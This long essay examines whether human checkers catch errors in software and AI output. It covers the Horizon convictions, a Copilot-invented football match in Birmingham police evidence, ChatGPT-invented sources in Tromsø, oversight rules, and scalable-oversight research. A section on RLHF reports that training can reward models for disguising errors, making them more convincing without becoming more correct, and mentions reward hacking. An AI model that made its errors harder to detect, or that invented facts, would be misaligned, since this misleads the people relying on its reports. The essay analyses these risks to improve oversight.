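The government still plans to let judges hear long, technical fraud cases without a jury. Judges are specialists in law, but many may lack the scientific knowledge to assess technical evidence. The best-known survey of that knowledge, published by Sophia Gatowski and others in 2001, covered 400 US state court judges. In 1993, the US Supreme Court had told federal judges to consider, among other things, whether a scientific claim could be tested and how often a method went wrong. Only about 5% of the judges surveyed showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible for evidence to prove a scientific claim wrong, and about 4% clearly understood error rates.

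The year before, Kovera and McAuliff had asked 144 Florida judges whether they would let a jury hear about a particular study, and varied whether the study was sound. The flaws made no clear difference to the judges' decisions.

Both studies are American and more than 20 years old, so today's English judges may do better. Judges also have advantages that don't depend on scientific knowledge. They can take a report home, question the expert, and delay their decision while they think. Unlike a jury, a judge deciding a case alone gives reasons, so an appeal court can see where the judge went wrong. Moving fraud trials to judges might therefore make mistakes easier to correct on appeal, even if judges are no better at noticing them during the trial.

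### The Horizon convictions

Fraud cases often depend on accounting software, and the fullest record of courts trusting a faulty machine concerns Horizon, an ordinary accounting system that was not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office rolled it out to its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover the shortfalls it showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so it controlled access to records that could have helped the defendants.

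Many cases never went to trial. Subpostmasters had to declare regularly that their accounts balanced, and some who couldn't explain a shortfall signed anyway, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in return for the Post Office dropping the theft charge.

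A court that accepts a guilty plea doesn't normally test the evidence, so in Horizon cases with guilty pleas, no magistrate, judge or juror had to ask whether the system's figure was right. The first Horizon convictions to be quashed, in December 2020, were six from magistrates' courts.

Seema Misra asked a jury at Guildford Crown Court in 2010 to consider whether Horizon was wrong. The Post Office alleged that about £74,000 was missing from her branch in Surrey. The defence's expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but lacked the records needed to establish whether it had. The defence asked for more data, but the trial went ahead without much of it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution.

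Shortly before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that caused discrepancies in about 60 branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

It is hard to blame the jurors, who had to choose between one expert's theories about what might have gone wrong and the assurances of an engineer who worked on the system.

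A civil case finally exposed the faults. A group of 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office and obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which experts for both sides examined. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the others in May 2024.

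That check was very expensive. The subpostmasters settled for about £58 million, of which roughly £46 million went on legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Somebody accused of taking £36,000 could not have paid for a similar check.

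The rise in convictions was a simpler warning sign. Mayer Brown reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. Most of those 90 also came after the Post Office had begun using Horizon in 1996. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become far more dishonest or something had changed in how the Post Office detected and prosecuted them. A bench or jury could not see the rise from a single case, so it had no reason to ask which explanation was right.

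In March 2026, Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a floppy-disk program that branches used before Horizon. The person convicted in that case has died, and an elderly widower is waiting for the result.

### "The computer is always right"

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in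 criminal proceedings* (2025).

According to Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence*, the Law Commission seems to have given considerable weight to the legal scholar Colin Tapper's 1991 remark that most computer error is either immediately detectable or comes from mistakes in the data people enter. Even if this were still true, it would be a poor reason to trust computer evidence in court. People usually correct obvious errors before anyone calls the police, so the errors that reach a court are mainly those nobody noticed.

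A system can also be right nearly all the time and wrong in half of the cases that lead to a prosecution. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches, and each year its software wrongly reports a large shortfall at 20 of them. The other 99.8% of branches have no false shortfall. If 20 managers at those other branches steal money that year, the software will show 40 shortfalls, and half of the managers at the branches concerned will be innocent.

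This changes how good a checker has to be. Someone who assumed the software was right 99.8% of the time would think a checker needed a ratio of detections to false alarms above 499, but among the 40 managers facing an accusation, the ratio only has to be above 1. Even a fairly weak check by a jury could improve on accepting every shortfall as real, provided the jurors didn't treat the system's overall record as evidence about the case in front of them. The prosecution at Misra's trial relied on that record, arguing that a system in such wide use had to be robust.

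In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) argues that the presumption of reliability should cover only classes of instrument that courts have recognised as generally trustworthy. Mason points out that computer scientists don't presume that all software is reliable.

It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Probable Futures, an academic project, blames it for miscarriages of justice. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a writer who has followed the scandal closely, reports no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a subpostmaster. The presumption may still have led some subpostmasters to plead guilty, since a defendant who expects the court to trust the computer has more reason to do so.

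The old rule might not have saved Misra, because the Post Office could probably have met it by calling the same Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon was working. The defence would still have needed the error records to show otherwise. Disclosure therefore seems more important than the presumption, though a prosecutor who had to prove reliability would have had more reason to look for those records.

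The presumption fits AI especially badly. A till that adds up wrongly has a fault that an engineer can in principle find, but a language model that invents a sentence in a summary may be operating normally. Proof that it was "operating correctly" would then be weak evidence that the summary was accurate.

### Reform so far

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It had apparently not published a response by September 2026, and the presumption still seems to be in force.

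The reform under consideration would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device only captures or records. The ministry's examples of excluded evidence include breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports. Magistrates see many breathalyser readings in drink-driving cases, so the reform might not cover some of the machine evidence they see most often. However, police breathalysers need official approval, unlike AI summaries.

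In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption and required a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence, as Parallel Parliament records. Lord Keen, a Conservative, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear. The Ministry of Justice had warned earlier that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Lord Arbuthnot answered this kind of concern by saying that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and their criminal courts have not ground to a halt (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti*, 2026). Utah has had its own rule on machine-generated evidence since March 2026.

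After meeting the minister, Arbuthnot expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases, instead of legislating. This could be quicker, but Arbuthnot said it would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes the rules, agreed in June that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so if the same limit applies, new rules could make prosecutors reveal more about their software but could not abolish the presumption.

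After Horizon, that might still be the more useful half of the reform. Baroness Kidron asked in the same Lords debate how a person could argue that a system had a fault without proper access to it. Defendants would also need somebody who could read what the prosecution disclosed, since most subpostmasters and magistrates would have understood little of Fujitsu's error log.

### Contested trials and paper cases

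The table roughly compares what helped courts find the fault in Horizon. Its last row adds the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate, advised by a lawyer, decides minor cases such as speeding by reading the papers.

| Case | Expert challenging the software | Internal error records | Time spent on the evidence | Who decided | Fault found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's guilty plea | No | No | No trial | A judge | No |
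| Misra's trial, 2010 | Yes | Very few | Less than two weeks | Twelve jurors | No |
| Civil trial, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Months | One judge | Yes |
| A typical Single Justice Procedure case | No | No | Minutes | One magistrate | Unlikely |

Misra lost even though she had an expert to challenge the machine evidence and a jury of twelve to deliberate. The subpostmasters in the civil case won before a single judge, with far more records and time. The three cases weren't a controlled experiment, and the civil claimants had other advantages, such as hundreds of similar stories to compare. But the comparison suggests that an opposing expert needs access to the system's records to be much use, and that deliberation can't make up for evidence the jurors never saw.

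Magistrates' courts are often short of all these things. At the end of 2025 they had a backlog of 379,400 cases, according to Computer Weekly, which leaves little time for long arguments about software. The Ministry of Justice notes that computer evidence is common in high-volume prosecutions such as driving offences. If magistrates gain the power to impose longer sentences, they will hear more serious cases, some of which will depend on phone data or accounts. Most magistrates' courts have not kept a full recording of what people said, although Lammy promised audio recording in all of them.

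Evidence is tested least in Single Justice Procedure cases. Most defendants never respond, so nobody challenges the evidence, and the magistrate has no colleagues to discuss it with. In August 2024 the Chief Magistrate ruled that train companies had used the procedure to prosecute passengers for offences it did not cover, which affected an estimated 74,000 cases. That error went uncorrected for years even though it concerned law, the subject magistrates' legal advisers know best, and a fault inside a ticketing system would have been much harder to see.

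A magistrate who has doubts about a case being decided on paper can send it to an open hearing, where the defendant may turn up and dispute the evidence. But something in the papers has to raise the doubt first. If an AI system has summarised the evidence and left out the one detail that doesn't fit, the magistrate will probably have no reason to ask for a hearing.

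## Elected officials and AI-written reports

Few researchers have run experiments on elected officials, so most of the evidence about them comes from public failures. One exception is a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 US state legislators. The emails took left- or right-wing positions on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, trained on the students' letters, wrote the rest.

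Kreps and Kriner then compared how often the legislators replied. In their summary for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, they report a difference of just 2% overall and none on three of the six issues. They see this as a sign that somebody could use AI to fake a wave of public opinion and have legislators take it seriously.

The experiment tested whether legislators treat AI letters differently from human ones. Finding errors is a separate skill, which the experiment didn't test because the letters argued for opinions and had no wrong figures to catch. Some offices may answer everything they receive, so a reply doesn't show that the legislator thought a person had written the letter. A councillor who could always recognise AI writing would still have to find out whether the flood report was right. Knowing that AI wrote it would mainly be a reason to check the things AI often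 gets wrong, such as citations.

The civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment weighed an algorithm's advice against other evidence, but they were not elected officials. The best evidence on councillors comes from two cases, one in Birmingham and one in northern Norway, that outside investigators later examined in detail.

### The football match that never happened

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on the safety of sports events, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group brought together the council, the police and other bodies, and its members included two councillors who had campaigned against the match, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee.

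The police were the main advocates of the ban. They based their case on disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax. After the group's first meeting, its chair wrote to the police on 9 October asking for a "slightly more clear rationale", because some people had challenged the proposal. The police's reply the next day contained doubtful claims about Amsterdam, and the MPs found that some of its information came from an AI search.

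The group met again on 24 October, after the government had objected to the ban. This time the police brought a longer paper, in which they said that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other, and the false claim came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

The invented match can't have caused the ban, which was already a week old. The AI-derived claims in the letter of 10 October could have contributed, but the police were already recommending a ban before they sent the letter, so the group might well have reached the same decision without those claims.

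The chair's request for a clearer rationale was sensible, but it made the evidence worse. The MPs say the police used the opportunity to "harden" their case until it included false claims. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, and the MPs agreed. Someone who has already reached a conclusion will usually respond to a request for more support by finding it, and AI makes that very easy. The group would have learned more by asking the Dutch police, or by reading the Dutch justice inspectorate's report on the disorder, which had come out in May.

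### What it took to establish the facts

Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December that the West Ham match had never happened. West Ham had beaten Olympiacos, a Greek club, on the date given in the police paper. Mann chairs a supporters' group at Leeds United, had investigated the disorder in Amsterdam in person, and had advised Birmingham to bring the visiting fans in by coach instead of banning them. He had the knowledge to spot the mistake and a reason to read the paper critically.

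The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that one MP, Paul Kohler, quickly guessed where the match had come from. He asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, whether the force had done an AI search. Guildford said no and blamed the mistake on "social media scraping". On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot.

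The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, but it criticised his lack of curiosity. Tracing one false statement in a paper of eight or nine pages had taken two hearings, six weeks and a separate inspection.

The match was also the easiest error to prove, because looking up a fixture takes a minute. The number of fans was harder to check. The police had told MPs that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans deliberately targeted Muslim communities in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police denied this. Mann thought that somebody had wrongly combined two groups, around 400 fans in a casino and 50 to 70 others who had been involved in trouble. He could offer this explanation only because he had gone through the events with people in Amsterdam.

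The police evidence also gave too little weight to intelligence, held by the force since early September, that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The force's presentations to the group concentrated on the danger from the visiting fans. The MPs could see the imbalance because they had obtained the force's intelligence log and recordings of the meetings, but a councillor listening to the presentations had no log to compare them with.

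Another elected official, the West Midlands police and crime commissioner, had better access. His job is to hold the force to account, and although he did not sit on the safety group, he asked for its documents the day after the ban. After several briefings, he wrote to the MPs on 20 November without raising any concerns about the evidence. At a hearing on 1 December, he said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although he was still making inquiries. He also quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted that intelligence.

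Comparing two accounts of a riot takes no special training, so a lack of technical skill can't explain this failure. The MPs thought the commissioner had put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account. Whether the reason was loyalty or deference, the check failed even though he had a duty to make it and had the contrary evidence.

The MPs are also elected lay people, and their check worked. They had a well-informed critic as a witness, the force's own records, and the power to call the chief constable back. The subpostmasters who finally exposed Horizon's faults had similar advantages.

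The Home Affairs Committee wants the government to bar elected politicians from safety groups because of the risk of political influence, not because they are bad at judging evidence. In its April 2026 reply, the government promised to explore stronger guidance for the groups. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, was still investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff.

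### Seven invented sources in Tromsø

On 18 February 2025, Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway that was short of money, published a plan to close eight schools. A background document set out the research on school size and quality. Seven of its sources did not exist, according to PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), a review the municipality commissioned.

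According to PwC, staff asked ChatGPT to summarise a text about school sizes and then asked it for sources. It supplied some that looked right, with plausible authors, titles and publishers. A source added afterwards is poor evidence for a claim even if it exists, because the claim didn't come from it.

The local newspaper, iTromsø, was using AI in the opposite order. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first searched thousands of pages of municipal documents, then answered a journalist's question from the passages it found, with exact references. The answers could still be wrong, but a journalist with no training in school planning could check them against the cited documents.

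The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009* credits residents with discovering the false sources. PwC credits staff in teacher education at the University of Tromsø, who checked the plan's references while writing a formal response to it. They told the media, which contacted the municipality on 27 March, 37 days after publication. iTromsø's reporters confirmed the finding by searching library catalogues and the national register of research, and by phoning researchers the document cited.

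Many parents and school staff had already complained at public meetings in March that the plan had a weak factual basis and thin analysis. Giske and colleagues say these complaints led the newspaper to look more closely at the text, where it noticed repetition and a lack of local analysis. So lay people who knew the schools did recognise an omission, which is usually the hardest kind of error to catch. But a complaint about thin analysis is much easier to answer than evidence that a cited book doesn't exist, and the municipality halted the consultation only after the false sources came out.

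Someone inside the municipality had also questioned the sources, asking in a comment on the working draft whether AI had generated them. iTromsø later reported that someone had warned of errors in the sources two months before publication. PwC found that each author was responsible for checking their own text, but no single person was responsible for the whole. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, for a presentation the following Monday. Nobody acted on the warning, so it does not count towards the detection rate.

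The councillors had not yet voted, so the case doesn't show whether they would have caught the errors. PwC concludes that the false sources did not affect the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. That may be true, but research that didn't exist could still have persuaded a councillor who was unsure about larger schools to vote for the proposal.

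The background document also described a matrix for comparing schools on factors such as capacity, cost and quality, but staff told PwC that they had not used it for the assessments in the plan because the factors were too difficult to quantify. A councillor who read the description would reasonably have believed that the matrix had helped decide which schools should close, and a search for missing books would not have revealed the problem. PwC discovered it by interviewing the people who did the work, but still couldn't tell what had been decisive.

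Finding out how staff had used ChatGPT took longer. The municipality refused to release the chat logs, and iTromsø appealed for months before the county governor decided that freedom of information law covered them. The newspaper published its findings from several hundred pages of logs in September, six months after the false sources became known.

### Outsiders with a motive, officials with a duty

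Reports by Deloitte, the consulting firm, have also contained invented references. An academic in health law found them in a report that the Australian government had published in 2025, and journalists found them in a report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy in April 2026 because of invented references.

| Case | Invented material | Who had received or accepted it | Who exposed it | Time until exposure |
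|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | A football match | A safety group that included councillors | A government adviser, at a hearing held by MPs | 39 days at most |
| Tromsø | Seven research sources | Senior officials; councillors had not voted | University staff, then journalists | 37 days |
| Deloitte, Australia | References | A government department | A health law academic | Under two months |
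| Deloitte, Newfoundland | References | The provincial government | Journalists | About six months |

One reading of the table is that outsiders with their own reasons to examine a document check it better than the officials responsible for approving it. None of the people who exposed these errors had the job of approving the document. The university staff in Tromsø wanted to respond to the plan, Mann disagreed with the ban, and journalists want a story.

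Outsiders also have the advantage of numbers. If each of 200 readers independently has a 2% chance of noticing a false source, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will. An official with a 30% chance of noticing it is a much better checker than any one of those readers, but is more likely to miss it than the group is.

However, the table undercounts the false sources that officials catch. If a councillor or manager notices one in a draft, somebody deletes it and no newspaper reports it. Suppose 100 draft reports contain invented sources, officials catch 90 of these reports, and outsiders later find 8 of the remaining 10. The public record would then show eight successes for outsiders and none for officials.

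The cases give better evidence about what happens after someone raises a warning. In Tromsø, municipal insiders and outside academics both suspected the sources. The insiders' warnings had no effect, but the academics took theirs to the media and the consultation stopped. Being able to raise a warning independently may therefore matter as much as the checker's motive.

A more hopeful reading is that lay people can find errors when checking is easy. Confirming that a cited source exists is the quickest of the five checks on a flood report, and the journalists in Newfoundland did it without being specialists in health staffing. In Tromsø and Australia, though, the first outsiders to report a problem were academics. Anyone with a library catalogue could then confirm it. Knowing the subject seems to help people notice that something is odd, even when proving it takes no expertise.

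Lay overseers may also fail to make easy checks. Anyone in Birmingham's safety group could have looked up the West Ham match, but no one exposed it publicly until a witness did so before MPs. Of the cases in the table, Birmingham is the only one in which councillors clearly took part in the decision, and the group had banned the fans before it received the paper with the invented match. There is therefore too little evidence to say how often elected officials catch false sources.

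### The errors that nobody finds

Every case in the table came to light because the report referred to something that did not exist. The cases are therefore little evidence of which errors are common in AI-written reports, because an invented source is unusually easy to prove. A critic can do it by searching for the source and perhaps emailing the supposed author, whereas showing that a rainfall model is unsuitable means winning an argument with whoever chose it.

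Suppose that out of 100 published reports, 10 have invented sources and another 10 use an unsuitable method. If outsiders find 80% of the invented sources and 5% of the unsuitable methods, the public will hear about eight of the first kind and, on average, half a case of the second. In general, the share of known cases that involve invented sources is

s·a / (s·a + m·b)

where s and m are the numbers of reports with invented sources and unsuitable methods, and a and b are the chances that somebody exposes each. With these figures the share is 94%, although the two faults are equally common. If unsuitable methods were four times as common as invented sources, the share would still be 80%. The percentages are made up, but any large gap between a and b will have a similar effect.

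Within ten days of its story about the false sources in the Tromsø school documents, iTromsø reported that the documents also contained 100 calculation errors and several pages copied from old research. The documents had been public for more than five weeks before the scandal broke. The invented sources gave people a reason to check the rest, and without them the calculation errors might never have made the news. In Birmingham, the police's selective account of the risks came out only because the ban had become a national controversy.

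The selection problem may also get worse as AI improves. If false citations are among the first errors that developers train away, as Wei's verifier's law suggests, scandals of this kind will become rare. A council could easily take their rarity as evidence that AI-written reports had become reliable, even if the reports' methods and omissions were as bad as before.

Counting scandals can't settle how often reports contain serious errors, so a council could pay specialists to examine a random sample of its past reports, including ones nobody had complained about. But even if the specialists examined 30 reports and found no serious errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

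## Rules and training methods that assume a competent checker

A human check improves on accepting every AI output only if the ratio of the checker's detection rate to their false-alarm rate is above p/(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy. The main European, British and American rules that rely on a human checker don't require anyone to measure that ratio. Most of them require the checker to have something that should help, such as training, authority or an awareness of automation bias.

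### Competence without a test

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that help judges research facts and apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and overrule them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

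Awareness is probably the weakest of these requirements, because the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the computer aid could be wrong and still usually followed its bad advice. Competence should matter more, but the Act sets no test of it. Article 15 requires developers to state how accurate their systems are, so a court that bought one would learn p but not how many errors its own judges catch.

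The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition cameras. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Two people who each catch half of the false matches would together catch 75% if their mistakes were independent, but both are looking at the same two faces, so a strong likeness will probably fool both.

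These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force the week before postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, but argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A flood report that a council officer wrote with an ordinary chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

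Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the article, but under guidance from European regulators, the review must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further, holding that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

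By that reasoning, a reviewer who nearly always defers to the machine may not count as a reviewer. But the obvious way to measure deference is to count how often a reviewer overrules the machine, and a reviewer could raise that number by overruling it at random.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act doesn't require the involvement to make decisions more accurate.

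The new law also allows more decisions to be made without a human, provided the person affected can contest the result and have a person review it. This may be a good use of a lay reviewer, because the person affected often knows what is wrong. A defendant who told a probation officer about giving up drinking in March can point to the line that says the opposite.

### Judges who must verify

The English judiciary's AI guidance, last updated in October 2025, tells magistrates as well as judges to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they rely on it. It also lists signs that somebody has used AI to write a court document, such as unfamiliar case names, American spelling and arguments that don't fit the reader's general understanding of the law. A lay magistrate would need the legal adviser's help to spot such arguments, and none of the signs would reveal that an estimate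 of a phone's location used a bad method.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* followed in October 2026. It covers tools used by the judiciary or on its behalf, which seems to exclude the probation service's transcription tool. According to a summary in Scottish Legal News' *England*, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it.

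According to the same summary, the judiciary's trials have assessed how much human checking the tools need. Nothing else in these rules and guidance documents comes as close to measuring human checking. But the amount needed will depend on who does the checking, and a trial with High Court judges would provide little evidence about a bench of volunteers.

### A rule that would test the machine

In US federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI has to show that it is reliable, but a witness who isn't an expert may not have to. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) relays a law professor's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer, for example, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

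Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. Under the latest draft, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the side offering the AI's output would have to convince the judge that it came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts of the case. This would ordinarily mean calling an expert. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. The judge would also consider whether those tests resembled the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side had access to the system.

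Admitting output only from reliable systems is a sensible way to protect jurors who can't judge the content, because it depends on evidence about the machine instead of on the jurors' skill. It also makes the jurors' own check harder to justify. If judges admitted only the output of systems that were right 99% of the time in cases like the one being tried, jurors would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one to improve on believing all of it.

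The draft suggests that judges should tell jurors that machine evidence can be wrong. *AI evidence in jury trials* (Runyon, 2025) reports similar proposals from a panel of court specialists, who also wanted "red flag" training for jurors. One panellist, Maura Grossman, worried that too much warning and training would make jurors cynical about all evidence, even genuine evidence. The mock jury research supports her worry, since an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of both sound and flawed studies.

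Rule 707 is not close to taking effect. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Some said there was no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that courts were already seeing AI output without an expert. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee planned a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed.

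| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | Proof that the checker can detect errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Awareness of automation bias; competence, training and authority | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018 | More than token review, according to regulators | No |
| UK successor to Article 22 | In force since February 2026 | Meaningful human involvement | No |
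| English judicial guidance and position statement | Issued October 2025 and October 2026 | The judge checks, verifies and approves | No |
| Draft US Rule 707 | On hold; 2029 at the earliest | The judge finds the AI reliable | No, only proof about the AI |

### What raters' approval teaches

People also check AI systems' work during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, raters compare answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the AI to write answers that the second model scores highly. A mistake by raters can therefore affect many later answers.

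Suppose, to keep things simple, that raters approve or reject each answer. With a detection rate h and a false alarm rate f, the share of answers they approve is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + p(h − f)

If lay raters reject wrong answers more often than right ones, h − f in the term p(h − f) is positive, and a more accurate AI earns more approval. The ratio of h to f therefore only has to be above 1, as it was for every group of lay people in the experiments on noticing errors. Someone could be a useful rater even if their checks would spoil more finished reports than they fixed.

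The term 1 − h is a problem because the AI can also earn approval by making its errors harder to notice. If raters catch 45% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, they approve 83% of the answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time. If the AI eliminated a third of its errors, approval would rise to 87%. If it instead kept all its errors but disguised them so that raters caught only 30%, approval would rise to 87.5%, so training would reward the disguise slightly more.

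In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human-style feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had trained them to deceive. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

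### Debate as a source of rewards

Debate could help by raising h. Elasky and colleagues tested this by having AI judges label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, so that the labels could serve as rewards. In the three pairings of models where a critic helped, the judges approved bad answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many good ones as before, so the critic had improved their sensitivity rather than just making them more suspicious.

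Elasky and colleagues argue that it is worse to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because the first teaches the AI that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Judges who heard only from the answer's author became more likely to agree with the answer, whether or not it was right.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer could use a shorter process with one answer, one critique and one verdict. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers audit this process before relying on it, to test whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims or merely summarises them. The laws on human oversight contain no comparable test of the checker.

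They tested only five pairings, so they treat the conditions for success as a well-supported hypothesis. They used only tasks with known answers, and measured the labels without training a model on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does cover training and reports less reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly, but it also uses AI judges. Neither result shows that lay people would give better rewards after a debate.

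### Specialists who only rule things out

Some questions need several kinds of expertise, so no single specialist can check the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often rule out heart disease.

The researchers' method uses multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is right. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out only one option. A large number of no answers can still show how accurate an AI is.

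Suppose there are four options, and the AI chooses the ruled-out one 10% of the time. Whenever the AI is wrong, there is a one in three chance that the specialist ruled out the particular wrong option it chose. The AI must therefore be wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%. In general,

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option. Here q is 0.9, so accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

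Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the answer, so the method needs more labels. To reach the same precision, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. With four options and an AI that is right 70% of the time, that is nearly four times as many. Yin and colleagues tried the method on finance and medical questions. They also used its estimates to choose between designs for an AI agent, and report that this improved the agent's performance.

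The estimate assumes that specialists don't make mistakes in their own field. If 1% of their rejections ruled out the right answer, an AI that was right 95% of the time would look only about 92% accurate, because the formula triples each apparent error.

A council could divide the checking of a flood report in the same way, even though the report isn't multiple choice. A hydrologist would judge whether the model is unsuitable, an accountant whether the costs are implausible, and a councillor, as the specialist on the town, whether its description is out of date. The method doesn't deal with omissions, though, because somebody has to write the list of options first, and nobody is responsible for checking what the list leaves out.

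### Sources, audits and first answers

The easiest remedy is to make authors attach the exact passage behind each claim. A councillor checking a flood report could then read 40 passages at three minutes each in two hours, instead of spending 10 to 15 hours on the full sources, and a program could confirm that the quotations were genuine. In the debate experiments, lay judges did best by a wide margin when they could see verified quotations from a text they could understand.

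The author has to start from the sources, because an AI asked for them afterwards may invent some, as happened in Tromsø. Even a genuine passage can be misleading if the next page contradicts it, and no quotation can show that a rainfall model suits the river.

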